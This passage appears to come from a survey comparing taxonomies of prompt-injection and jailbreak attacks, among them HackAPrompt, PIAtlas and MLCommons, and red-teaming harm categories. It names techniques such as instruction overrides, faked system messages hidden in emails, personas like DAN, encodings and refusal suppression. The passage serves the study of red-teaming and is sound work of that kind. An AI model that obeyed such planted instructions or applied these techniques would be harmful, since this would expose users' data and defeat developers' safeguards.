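| Anomalous token | Transformer translatable tokens | Equal | Both exploit oddities in how models split text |
| Simple instruction | Prompt injection | Narrower | It is one way to override the developer |
| Defined dictionary | Give examples | Narrower | It puts the examples in a lookup table |
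| Distractor instructions; negated distractor instructions | Distraction | Narrower | Distraction also includes unrelated settings |
| Compound instruction | Ignore previous instructions | Broader | Any two instructions qualify |
| Context switching | World building; emulations | Broader | Any context that makes the model easier to control qualifies |
| Task deflection | Switching genres | Broader | Any disguise for the task qualifies, including a request for code |
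| Special case | Strong arm attack | Overlapping | Both attach a label that gives an instruction special status |
| Context continuation | Goal hijacking | Overlapping | Both redirect the model from within the existing text |
| Context termination; separators | Stop sequences | Overlapping | All three make the original task look finished |
| Obfuscation | Code & encode | Overlapping | Both include encodings, but only obfuscation includes typos |
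| Payload splitting | Code & encode | Overlapping | Attackers often store the pieces in code-like variables |
| Virtualization | Escalating | Overlapping | Both work gradually over several turns |
| Instruction repetition | Synonymous language | Overlapping | Both can reword the same request |
| Style injection | Switching genres | Overlapping | Both prescribe the form of the answer |
| Refusal suppression; prefix injection; typos; translation; fill in the blank; text completion as instruction; recursive; context overflow | None | Absent | |

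Fourteen interview techniques have no counterpart in HackAPrompt's list: iPython, matrices, formal language, servile language, capitalizing, reverse psychology, identity characteristics, social hierarchies, claim authority, regenerate response, clean slate, changing temperature, perspective-shifting and ask for examples. The code injection entry may correspond to iPython, but it is undefined, so it is impossible to tell.

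Under a strict rule, only equal entries count as matches. Under a loose rule, narrower, broader and overlapping entries count too. An interview strategy or category counts as matched when at least one of its techniques does.

| Coverage | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt's techniques, by the interview list | 5 of 29 (17%) | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| Interview techniques, by HackAPrompt's list | 5 of 32 (16%) | 18 of 32 (56%) |
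| Interview strategies, by HackAPrompt's list | 4 of 12 (33%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Interview categories, by HackAPrompt's list | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The Jaccard overlap under the strict rule is 5 / (29 + 32 − 5), or about 0.09. The loose rule gives no single number of shared entries, because several techniques in one taxonomy can match the same entry in the other.

A different coder would change some of these figures. Someone might treat stop sequences and separators as equal, which would raise the strict count to six. Several loose matches are weak. Instruction repetition happens within one prompt, while the interviewee who described synonymous wordings meant sending the prompt again. Payload splitting and context continuation are also doubtful. Without these three, the loose coverage of HackAPrompt's list would fall from 21 to 18 techniques, or 62%. Either change would still leave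 a large gap between the strict and loose results.

### Matches, misfiled items and gaps

The clearest matches are encoding, ignoring earlier instructions, giving the model a role, and odd tokens, but even these are imperfect. The interview technique of ignoring previous instructions also includes commands that merely announce a new instruction, so it is arguably slightly broader than context ignoring. The match for role play depends on comparing techniques instead of strategies, because the interview list's roleplaying strategy also includes the attacker's own claims to authority, which HackAPrompt's list does not cover.

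Both lists include worked examples as a technique attackers use, but they group them with different techniques. Inie and colleagues put "give examples" under stylizing, together with formal language and capital letters. The participant they quote was explaining how to fix a disappointing answer. In HackAPrompt's list, few shot is a separate attack, most closely related to the defined dictionary attack, which contains such examples. Schulhoff and colleagues illustrate few shot with a series of translations in the opposite direction from what the developer asked for, so that a model following the pattern abandons its task.

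Some entries probably appear in only one taxonomy. Socratic questioning, in the interview list, tries to bring out a model's bias against a social group, which didn't help contest entrants who needed the model to produce a fixed phrase. The interview list has nothing like refusal suppression or context overflow, though context overflow was useful mainly because of the contest's rules.

Meta-prompting, in which the attacker asks the model for help, is also missing from HackAPrompt's list. The recursive attack is similar in that it uses text a model has written, but that text is an instruction to a second model rather than advice to the attacker.

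The contest's winning team reported asking ChatGPT and Claude for advice about an obstacle on the ninth challenge, although this did not lead to a solution. The conversation was not part of any submitted prompt, so a list of prompt techniques would not include it. When a crosswalk shows that a category is missing from a list, that is evidence about what the list covers, and only indirectly about what attackers do.

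Whether an attack has a match in another taxonomy can depend on the level at which someone looks, as translation and typos show. Translation matches the description of Inie and colleagues' language category, which they compare to a person switching from English to Swahili. But it matches none of the strategies or techniques within that category, because none involves another human language. Typos are also absent at every level below the category, and the participant quoted on formal language recommended avoiding spelling errors.

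### How broad categories inflate a match

Coverage of the interview list rises with each step up the hierarchy, from 56% of techniques to 75% of strategies and 80% of categories under the loose rule, which counts a broad entry as matched if any one of its techniques matches. The evidence is the same at each level, but a broader entry has more chances to match.

Suppose each technique in a list independently has a 0.3 probability of having a counterpart in another list. The interview list has about three techniques per strategy and seven per category. The probability that at least one technique has a counterpart would then be 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66 for a strategy with three techniques and 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92 for a category with seven. If one such counterpart is enough to count as a match, a researcher who compared only the categories would report over 90% agreement between lists that share about 30%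 of their techniques.

A single broad definition can have an even larger effect. Every challenge in HackAPrompt required entrants to override the developer's instructions, so nearly all of the 29 techniques, including context overflow and typos, could count as the interview list's "prompt injection". The loose coverage would then be close to 100%. To avoid this, the crosswalk matches prompt injection only to simple instruction, which consists only of an overriding instruction.

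HackAPrompt's context switching is similarly broad. It is the only counterpart in the crosswalk for three interview techniques: unreal computing, opposite world and scenarios. Without it, HackAPrompt's loose coverage of the interview techniques would fall from 18 of the 32 to 15, or 47%.

Persuasion is another example. Damianakis and Psounis place all forty of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques in one class, social engineering. This suits a taxonomy that sorts attacks by mechanism, but it means any list with a persuasion category can appear to cover all forty. The interview list has a persuasion strategy with only three techniques, one of which, escalating, corresponds to foot-in-the-door on Zeng and colleagues' list. A match between the headings would hide the fact that the interview list has nothing specific for social proof, negotiation or scarcity.

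Coverage alone does not protect against such matches, because a list with the single category "attack" covers every other list completely. ARI offers some protection, since a team that puts all six attacks from the earlier example into one group has an ARI of 0 with the team that used three pairs. If researchers don't have the same attacks sorted under both lists, they can at least report coverage at several levels of detail and how many matches depend on the same broad entry.

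### The claim that later lists confirm the interviews

In an epilogue to the December 2024 version of their paper, Inie and colleagues compare their results with five taxonomies that appeared after their interviews. They write that "the vast majority of the categories in other taxonomies overlap" with their own, though they allow that the other taxonomies may use different axes. They conclude that the later taxonomies confirm their findings. They give three examples but do not map the categories to one another or count how many overlap.

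One match pairs Rao and colleagues' orthographic techniques, which change how words are written, with the interview list's whole language category. That category also includes prompt injection, polite wording and worked examples, so the match is between a fairly narrow entry and a very broad one. Another match pairs Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts with the persuasion strategy. The headings correspond, but few of the techniques under them do.

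The third example pairs "role play" in Yu and colleagues' list with "roleplaying" in Inie and colleagues' interview list. The names are almost identical, but the boundaries differ. Inie and colleagues count DAN as roleplaying, while Yu and colleagues have a separate category for prompts that make a model imitate another AI, where DAN would go. Yu and colleagues' role play category also includes imagined scenarios, which Inie and colleagues put under world building.

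HackAPrompt's list is one of the five taxonomies cited, though none of the three examples comes from it. The crosswalk partly supports the claim. Inie and colleagues speak of overlap, so the loose rule is the fairer test, and 72% of HackAPrompt's techniques pass it. This is a clear majority, but "vast majority" is generous because more than a quarter of the techniques have no counterpart and three of the 21 matches are doubtful. Under the strict rule, only 17% of the techniques pass, which contradicts the claim.

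The overlap is not enough to confirm the interview findings, because 14 of the 32 interview techniques are missing from HackAPrompt's list. Some of these gaps are only weak evidence against the findings. Starting a new session, regenerating an answer and changing the temperature leave no trace in a prompt, and the contest gave participants no reason to look for bias. The omission of capital letters and formal or servile wording from the list cannot be explained this way, because they would have been visible in the contest prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues examined the use of "please" and other common words, but they did not list tone as a technique.

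## What a comparison of 44 schemes found and why their categories differ

The crosswalk between the interview and contest lists covers only two taxonomies. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published a much larger one. They read every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injections and jailbreaks that they could find from 2022 to September 2026, and copied the categories of 44 of them word for word. They then matched each scheme to their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, rather than compare every pair, which would take 946 crosswalks.

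This saves a great deal of work, but two categories in the same PIAtlas class may not match. For example, Base64 and synonyms both count as obfuscation in PIAtlas, but a list with only Base64 has no techniques in common with a list with only synonyms. The results therefore depend on how PIAtlas divides attacks.

### Six parts of an attack text

PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text. Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed. In their running example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. They asked what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply, and settled on six parts. Each part corresponds to a decision they attribute to the model, such as working out where the text came from or weighing the reasons for complying. They present these decisions as a simplified account of how models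 behave, not of how the software works inside.

| Class | Part that changes | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancel earlier instructions, or add the request as one more step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Format the text like a system message or the output of a tool |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to read and inspect | Encode, misspell, reword or translate the request |
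| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claim to be the user's boss, or claim that there is an emergency |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Give the model a persona, or set the request in a story or game |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Dictate the opening words, or forbid a refusal |

The six classes contain 34 techniques, which in turn contain 131 sub-techniques. Role play is a technique called "persona" within scenario framing.

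PIAtlas leaves out an attack's delivery (how the text reaches the model), its goal, and the search method used to find the wording. An attacker can change all three without changing the construction. For example, the same persona can be typed into a chat window or hidden in a web page.

Many attacks are close to the boundary between two categories, so the taxonomy includes rules for deciding where they belong. Claiming in a sentence to be the developer is social engineering, but faking a developer's message with special formatting is structural spoofing. Arguing that the model has no reason to refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. Asking the model to translate a text is instruction manipulation, and writing the request in another language is obfuscation.

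Annotators test for the classes in a fixed order. They start with obfuscation, because they have to decode hidden text before they can judge anything else, and finish with instruction manipulation. A text that fits none of the other five classes counts as instruction manipulation, since every injection gives some kind of instruction.

### What the 44 schemes contain

The 44 schemes contain 1,488 categories. Damianakis and Psounis matched 779 (52%) to at least one of the six classes. The other 709 (48%) sort attacks by something other than construction, and none of them required a seventh class. For example, the study of 78 jailbreak prompts by Liu and colleagues also lists eight kinds of prohibited content, which are goals.

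The 1,488 entries are not all separate findings. A finely divided scheme contributes more entries than a coarse one. Zeng and colleagues list forty persuasion techniques, while the LLMail-Inject email contest has three broad labels. Some schemes also reuse entries from others. Attack Atlas, a 2024 list for practitioners by Rawat and colleagues, includes all forty of Zeng's techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that no two schemes divide construction in the same way. HackAPrompt lists 29 techniques, while Open-Prompt-Injection, a 2024 benchmark, has five types of attack. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues puts most handwritten attacks under one heading, "manual template". The finding rules out exact agreement, but it doesn't measure how far apart the schemes are. Two schemes differ if even one boundary is in a different place, and two careful people sorting the same prompts would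 rarely produce identical lists.

Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the paper's main table have a category for structural spoofing. One is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. NIST's taxonomy has no such category, and neither does the list of top risks from OWASP, a security nonprofit. The paper counted a scheme only if one of its own categories named this class of attack. Rao and colleagues, for instance, include conversations with fake speaker labels among their examples but have no category for them.

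Broad classes make matches easy to find, so this comparison was more likely to overstate coverage than understate it. Even so, 21 schemes had no entry for a method that most attackers in LLMail-Inject used, by the same paper's count. One likely reason is that many of the schemes began with jailbreaks. Someone who types a jailbreak is already the user, and has less need to pose as a trusted source than someone who plants text in an email.

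### Role play in different schemes

An appendix to the PIAtlas paper has a card for each scheme, showing where each of its categories fits in the taxonomy. Readers can use the cards to trace one idea across the schemes.

Most of the schemes have at least one category that covers personas, but the number varies. NIST has one, "role-play". Liu and colleagues have "character role play", "sudo mode" and "simulate jailbreaking", which all fall under the persona technique in PIAtlas. A 2024 list of injections by Rossi and colleagues has no entry called role play, but it does have "double character", for prompts that ask for two answers, one of them from an unrestricted persona.

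The nine labels that Pfister and colleagues used for the Gandalf password game include no persona category. The nearest is "output fiction", for prompts that ask for a story or something similar containing the password. Role-playing appears only as an example in their description of possible attacks. This is a little surprising because they modelled their labels on HackAPrompt's list, which has a persona category.

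Names travel between schemes more easily than definitions do. "Virtualization" appears in at least five of them, and HackAPrompt's version came from the paper by Kang and colleagues. According to the cards, it covers something different nearly every time:

| Scheme | What "virtualization" covers |
|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | A story or script, sometimes with small commitments that lead up to the request |
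| HackAPrompt | A persona, which the attacker may build up over several prompts |
| Rossi and colleagues | A special mode, an unrestricted AI, a simulation or a fiction |
| Attack Atlas | A persona, a simulation or a fiction |
| CyberSecEval (security tests from 2024) | A fiction or hypothetical, although "hypothetical scenario" is also a separate category |

Five lists agree on the category's name. Their definitions overlap, but a plain persona with no story around it would qualify under some and not others.

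Even attacks with the same name can fall into different classes. Damianakis and Psounis class HackAPrompt's "few shot" attack as instruction manipulation because its examples are pairs of inputs and outputs with no speaker labels. They class the "few-shot" attacks in Tensor Trust, the bank account game, as structural spoofing because these imitate earlier exchanges between a user and the model.

### Obfuscation in different schemes

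Obfuscation is a broader idea, so the table divides it into four tricks: encoding the request, replacing words with synonyms or code words, writing in another language, and splitting the request into pieces. It shows where six schemes put each trick, based on the cards. A dash means the card lists no category for that trick. The last row is a 2026 survey of jailbreaks by Hong and colleagues.

| Scheme | Encoding | Substitute words | Another language | Splitting |
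|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Syntactic transformation | – | Translation | Payload splitting |
| Rossi and colleagues | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | – | Payload splitting |
| Attack Atlas | Token smuggling | Pseudonym; slang | Low-resource or uncommon dialect | Payload splitting |
| NIST | Special encoding; character transformation | Word transformation | Prompt-level transformation | Word transformation |
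| Gandalf | Input obfuscation | Indirect | Non-English input | – |
| Hong and colleagues | Obfuscation and encoding | Substitution and synonyms | Obfuscation and encoding | Decomposition |

The six schemes largely agree on which tricks to include, but much less on how to group them. All six include encoding, and each of the other tricks appears in five. Rossi and colleagues group synonyms with encodings, NIST groups synonyms with split requests, and Hong and colleagues group encodings with foreign languages. HackAPrompt classes encoding and translation as obfuscation, but links payload splitting to task deflection, in which the attacker disguises the task.

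PIAtlas puts all four tricks in one class but lists each as a separate technique. Its techniques separate the tricks much as Attack Atlas does, so whether PIAtlas agrees with another scheme can depend on whether someone compares classes or techniques.

The word "obfuscation" can also mean disguising either the request or the answer. Gandalf's labels include "output obfuscation", for prompts that ask the model to disguise its answer, perhaps by spelling the password backwards. PIAtlas classifies this as output coercion, because the attacker has changed the form of the response and left the request readable. Inie and colleagues put both encoded requests and encoded answers under one strategy, "code & encode".

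### Could the crosswalk have found a seventh class?

Damianakis and Psounis describe the crosswalk as an external test of whether six classes are enough. But they derived those classes partly from attacks in the published literature, along with how developers train and prompt models and how models imitate human writing. The 44 schemes describe many of the same attacks, so the classes were likely to fit the schemes. Applying the classes unchanged to schemes that appear later would be a harder test.

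Some entries lack a definition or an example, so they had no real chance of failing to fit a class and cannot reveal a missing one. Liu and colleagues give no example of their "logical reasoning" pattern, which the cards place under argument and obligation, a social engineering technique. The cards also place HackAPrompt's "code injection", which is undefined.

Many other categories could fit more than one class. For four of the ten patterns in the list by Liu and colleagues, the class or combination of classes depends on the prompt. Their broader type "attention shifting" could belong to any of four classes. "Cognitive manipulation", a category from the security company HiddenLayer, could belong to any of five, and the "mixed technique" category in Attack Atlas could belong to all six.

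These placements may be accurate, since broad categories contain varied attacks. But the crosswalk counts a category as matched once any class fits part of it. If "cognitive manipulation" also included an attack that fit none of the six classes, the crosswalk could easily miss it.

Two other features of the method make a failure unlikely. Instruction manipulation covers any injection that fits nowhere else, and a category that does not describe how an attack is built can go to one of eight other axes, including delivery, goal, the target of the attack and the reason a model fails.

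Context overflow, from the HackAPrompt contest, is hard to classify. The cards list its padding under obfuscation, along with other kinds of filler, but the padding did not need to hide anything. It worked by leaving the model room for only a short answer. Output coercion might fit better, since the attacker controls the length of the response, but the attacker does this by using up space rather than by giving the model a rule about length. The space a text takes up is arguably a seventh part that an attacker can change.

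Damianakis and Psounis have rules for such arguments. They would add a class only if it met four conditions:

- It works by changing a part of the text that no existing class covers.
- It could not become a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- A different kind of defence targets it.

They would merge two classes if models read both parts in one decision, or if every technique in one class could move to the other without changing how it works. They call the number six a heuristic and concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense.

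Putting the conditions in writing is a strength, because critics can see what evidence would count. The conditions also partly explain the result, since a category that appeared in only one or two of the 44 schemes could not have produced a new class, whatever it described. The first condition for a merger is hard to apply because it concerns how models process text, which the six decisions describe only in simplified form. The crosswalk is good evidence that six classes are a workable way to file published categories, but much weaker evidence that attacks fall naturally into six kinds.

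### Different axes

Many disagreements between schemes arise because they sort attacks by different properties. Suppose an attacker writes a fake system message by hand and hides it in an email, so that an assistant forwards private notes. Wang and colleagues would call this a manual template, because they sort mainly by how the attacker produced the text. NIST would call it an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy, and in PIAtlas it is structural spoofing. All three descriptions are right, but someone who saw only the labels would not guess that they referred to the same attack.

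Mixing several axes in one list causes more trouble. Rossi and colleagues first divide injections by delivery, into direct and indirect. Their direct categories include "obfuscation", which describes the wording, and "adversarial suffix", which is a string that an optimization program computes. If a program searched for effective misspellings and added them to the end of a prompt, the result could reasonably go in either category.

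Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written on behalf of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They argue that if a prompt fits several branches of a taxonomy, annotators will label it differently and nobody can interpret a category's success rate. They want every branching point to use just one criterion.

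MLCommons set six requirements for a benchmark taxonomy. By its own assessment, its taxonomy met all six, while eight earlier frameworks each met between one and three. This is unsurprising, since MLCommons wrote the requirements for its own benchmark and the older schemes had other purposes, such as helping a company keep a register of risks.

### Different levels of detail

Schemes with the same axis can divide it at different levels of detail. Pfister and colleagues have one label for persuasion, which is probably enough for a game in which everyone wants a password. Zeng and colleagues' forty techniques could all fit under that label, so the two schemes do not conflict.

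Uneven detail within a list is harder to deal with. The Tensor Trust list includes both "roleplay" and "sentient door". The cards describe both as personas, with an added trigger phrase for the door. A researcher who compares this list with another has to decide whether to count the door separately, and the choice changes the number of entries and the proportion that match.

### The text, the intention and the conversation

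Damianakis and Psounis designed the tests in PIAtlas to work on the text alone, "without guessing the attacker's intent". The same words then get the same labels whoever wrote them, which should help annotators agree. Inie and colleagues built their list from what attackers said they were doing, so some of its entries do not suit such tests. PIAtlas has no class for starting a new session, and under its rules Socratic questioning would mostly look like an ordinary instruction or a request for fiction.

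Some definitions leave the intention unclear even when they seem to describe text. For example, Liu and colleagues' "assumed responsibility" has two possible readings. Both fall under social engineering, so the ambiguity affects comparisons of techniques but not of classes.

Researchers also label units of different sizes. In PIAtlas the unit is a span, the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts. Yu and colleagues gave one label to each whole prompt, and the red teamers at Scale AI gave one to each whole conversation.

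The size of the unit matters most for attacks that build up slowly. PIAtlas labels each turn separately and treats the arrangement of turns as delivery. But if an annotator judges each turn separately in a "hidden intention streamline" attack, one of Scale AI's tactics, they may find only plain instructions. The attacker, who knows where the conversation is going, would call all the turns together one attack with one tactic.

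### One label or several

Damianakis and Psounis compare their classes to chemical elements, which each have one place in the periodic table. An attack can contain several classes, just as a molecule can contain several elements. Most of the templates they labelled from existing benchmarks belong to at least two classes.

MLCommons took the opposite approach, assigning each attack to exactly one of seventeen categories. It groups these into eight broader categories, and those into four families.

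| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | Puts the request in an encoding or a structured format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or take on a persona | Direct overrides; role play and templates |
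| Composition and ordering | Relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

Maple and colleagues built the tree by adapting a method from Nickerson and colleagues. They drafted the four families from earlier taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge, and searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 for attacks. Then they assigned each attack to a leaf, revised the tree whenever an attack fitted two leaves or none, and planned to stop only when every attack fitted exactly one.

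The result is therefore tidy partly because of the stopping rule and partly because the scope excludes multi-turn attacks, attacks in other languages and text planted in documents. When a prompt combines several methods, the annotator chooses the dominant one. If none is clearly dominant, the prompt is outside the current taxonomy and is left for a later version.

The perturbation family shows how hard it is to keep to one axis. Plain perturbations are handmade edits for a particular prompt. Transfer perturbations are meant for reuse on many prompts and come from automated rewriting or long testing campaigns. Maple and colleagues want category membership to depend "solely on the observable properties of the prompt", but nobody can tell from a reworded sentence whether a person or a program reworded it. In PIAtlas, this difference would fall under search method and would not affect the class.

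The taxonomy allows only one label per attack to make results easier to compare, since no attack is counted twice. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used the taxonomy to choose twelve known attacks, which they applied to 264 harmful requests and tested on eight open-weight models. Role play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation each did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

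However, the categories contain very few attacks. The benchmark has twelve attacks for seventeen leaves, so at least five leaves went untested. All eight categories have at least one attack, but with only twelve in total, at least four categories have just one. The 35.7% rate may describe one or two particular templates better than it describes role play in general.

Maple and colleagues also keep the identities of the attacks secret, so that developers cannot train their models to resist only those attacks. This is a sensible precaution for a benchmark, but it means that only authorized reviewers can check whether each attack is in the right leaf.

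An invented example shows how much the treatment of combined attacks can matter. Suppose a team tests 100 prompts. Forty use only a persona, and 10 of them succeed. Another 40 use only an encoding, and 4 succeed. The remaining 20 use both, and 10 succeed.

| How the team labels the combined prompts | Success rate for personas | Success rate for encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 20 of 60 (33%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
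| Persona as the dominant method | 20 of 60 (33%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Encoding as the dominant method | 10 of 40 (25%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Left out | 10 of 40 (25%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

Depending on how prompts are labeled, the same responses can make encodings look almost as effective as personas or less than a third as effective. A scheme with one label per prompt also can't show that combining the two succeeds half the time, which is the most useful fact in this example. A scheme with several labels keeps that information, but one prompt can count toward the rates of several categories, so a high rate for encodings may be due to the personas used with them.

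Both schemes can satisfy Nickerson and colleagues' rule of one characteristic per dimension. The MLCommons taxonomy does so with a single dimension of seventeen leaves, and PIAtlas can if each of its six classes becomes a separate dimension with the values "present" and "absent". The MLCommons taxonomy classifies a prompt by the method that matters most, whereas PIAtlas records every method present.

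A team that expects others to reuse its data could list every method in a prompt and mark the dominant one. Other researchers could then reduce the labels to one per prompt if needed. If the team records only the dominant method, researchers who want the others would have to reread the prompts.

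## Whether harm categories converge

Teams that categorize attack strategies differently could still agree on harm categories, because an attacker can change strategy and still seek the same harm. But they could also agree without learning anything from the attacks, by drawing on laws, moderation rules and ideas of decency that predate attacks on language models.

### Crowdworkers' attacks in 2022

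*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that the AI company Anthropic collected and released before the launch of ChatGPT. The attackers were 324 US crowdworkers who tried to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They received a short list of example topics but no definition of harm, and they could avoid subjects they found upsetting. About 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection depends heavily on what a small group thought to try.

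To map all the conversations, the researchers used one of the language models to turn each conversation into a long list of numbers, then used a method called UMAP to reduce these lists to points on a plane, with similar conversations close together. They marked groups of points by hand and named them. The groups included requests for offensive or discriminatory remarks, requests for advice on violence, 916 attempts to obtain personal information, subtle requests for misinformation, and a small group about animal abuse. Because the researchers drew the boundaries themselves, someone else could have found more or fewer groups on the same map.

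They also had reviewers tag 1,000 of the conversations by topic. Three reviewers read each one and could choose up to two of 20 tags. The researchers had compiled the tags from published taxonomies of possible harms, the technology industry's moderation guidelines, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. They describe their analysis as "bottom-up", but that fits the map better than the tags, which came partly from existing categories.

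The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating), and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse. Reviewers also often used the tag "other", and Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive.

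These frequencies are a poor guide to which harms matter most. Some workers, who were paid per set of conversations, used a template to ask for an insulting term for one group after another, which probably raised the count for offensive language. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on code.

Ganguli and colleagues report low agreement between raters on whether an attack succeeded, but they give no agreement figure for the tags. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. It was 0.32 when the attacker and three reviewers rated success on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. It rose to 0.55 without the attacker's rating. The tags could be more or less reliable than these figures suggest, since people who disagree about whether a reply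 was bad enough to count may still agree that it was about violence.

### Harms that interviewees volunteered

Inie and colleagues did not ask their 28 interviewees directly about harms, but many came up. The researchers sorted these harms by whether the person writing the prompt wanted the harmful result and by who was affected.

| | Affects the person writing the prompt | Affects other people |
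|---|---|---|
| The person wants the result | Suggestions of self-harm; methods of tax evasion; drug recipes; ideas for crimes; cheating at homework; leaks of information | Automated hacking; physical injury by a robot; bullying on social media; phone scams; spam and targeted phishing |
| The person does not want it | Suggestions of self-harm; misinformation and reliance on invented text; violent or pornographic content | Reinforced bias; worse performance for some groups of people |

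Self-harm appears twice because the user's intention matters. One interviewee, who was testing a counselling model, described some ordinary problems, and the model suggested suicide. A list of topics would group this with cases where a user deliberately provoked such a reply, even though only the first user was surprised.

The division between oneself and others is less clear. Ideas for crimes are in the first column because the user receives them first, but a crime usually harms someone else. The researchers acknowledge that the table is not exhaustive.

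Elsewhere, the paper sorts the risks that interviewees hoped to discover into four rough groups: security holes, bias, toxic language and untruthfulness. Drug recipes, tax evasion and injury by a robot don't clearly fit any of them. The same interviews therefore produced two lists that cover different harms, probably because the four groups describe flaws in a model, while many entries in the table describe things people might do with it.

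The interviewees also had different priorities from the crowdworkers. They most often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking, and how easily an attacker could get into a system that accepts ordinary language. Several doubted that offensive language was among the most serious harms. The crowdworkers' instructions called for offensive remarks, which may explain much of the difference.

### Later exercises

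The obvious test of these lists would be to collect new attacks and then derive harm categories from them, but few later exercises worked in that order. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools and resources for developers, describes a selection of harm taxonomies released with datasets. The makers of each dataset defined the categories first and then found or wrote prompts to match.

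Public red-teaming events have mostly done the same. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran one in late 2024 to test four models for cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries took part in person, and 308 people from seven countries joined online. The experts, who came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, were told to write like ordinary users rather than use jailbreaks.

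Before the attacks, the experts discussed nine kinds of bias at two workshops, and each country voted for its three main concerns. The organizers had based the discussion on BBQ, a benchmark for social biases in the United States.

| Kind of bias | Countries that gave it priority |
|---|---|
| Gender | 5 |
| Geography | 5 |
| Socio-economic status | 5 |
| Religion | 4 |
| Race or ethnicity | 3 |
| National identity | 2 |
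| Age | 1 |
| Caste (added by India) | 1 |
| Physical appearance (added by South Korea) | 1 |
| Disability | 0 |
| Sexual orientation | 0 |

The South Korean experts added physical appearance to the organizers' list, which had geography but not appearance. The category wasn't entirely a local addition, because BBQ already includes it. Caste was new to both BBQ and the organizers' list.

A shared heading could also cover opposite concerns. Vietnam was the only country to prioritize age, and its experts worried about bias against the young because Vietnamese society gives older people more respect. IMDA contrasts this with the usual form of age bias in the West.

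The organizers reduced the priorities to five categories for the attacks. Annotators accepted 1,335 successful attempts from the in-person event, of which 26.1% concerned gender, 22.8% race, religion or ethnicity, 22.6% geography or national identity, 19.0% socio-economic status, and 9.5% challenges unique to one country. The first four shares are fairly even, possibly because participants earned bonus points for succeeding in several categories. The online event added 1,887 accepted attempts.

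Other exercises also used categories that existed before the attacks:

| Exercise | Participants or material | Harms tested | Where the categories came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot with NIST, 2024 | 457 participants | Harmful food advice; errors in travel advice; film and TV spoilers | Three scenarios set in advance |
| Event at the CAMLIS security conference, 2024 | People chosen from the pilot's 30 top scorers | Six risk categories | A published risk typology |
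| Second Singapore challenge, 2026 | Over 80 participants from 14 countries | Data leakage | The organizers' chosen focus |
| TukaBench, 2026 | 343 new prompts set in African contexts | Ten categories | An existing benchmark, JailbreakBench |

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the two American events in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They wanted public exercises partly because red teaming inside companies can favour the developers' harm categories over those that users might suggest. Yet participants at the conference attacked the models using categories from an existing typology, although the organizers also asked them to assess how useful it was. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the second Singapore event, which could hardly have found harms other than the one it was designed to test.

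*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an independent test. The researchers asked writers in Nigeria for harmful requests and kept JailbreakBench from them so that they would not imitate its style. The writers covered subjects missing from that benchmark, such as local government and regional conflicts. But the researchers then classified all the prompts under JailbreakBench's ten categories to make the results comparable. The prompts fitted those categories because the researchers had decided to use them, so the fit is weak evidence that the ten categories are enough.

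Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a research engineer in South Korea who derived categories from attacks. The engineer collected forum discussions by people trying to "tame" a social chatbot and sorted the interactions into six types of risk. Another interviewee, who ran sessions in Spanish and Basque, fixed 22 categories beforehand. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that categories fixed in advance can miss unexpected harms, while categories formed afterwards depend more on the researcher's judgement.

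Even without a fixed list of harms, a red-teaming exercise can steer people towards certain ones. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions did not define harm, while others contained a full taxonomy with criteria for each category. The researchers conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

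### What recurs and what is split differently

The crosswalk below compares the crowdworkers' attacks, the interviewees' harms and JailbreakBench's ten categories. It omits the first Singapore challenge, which looked only for bias. The crowdworkers' entries come from the groups on the map and the tags that Ganguli and colleagues discuss. The matches are loose, and someone else might place some entries differently.

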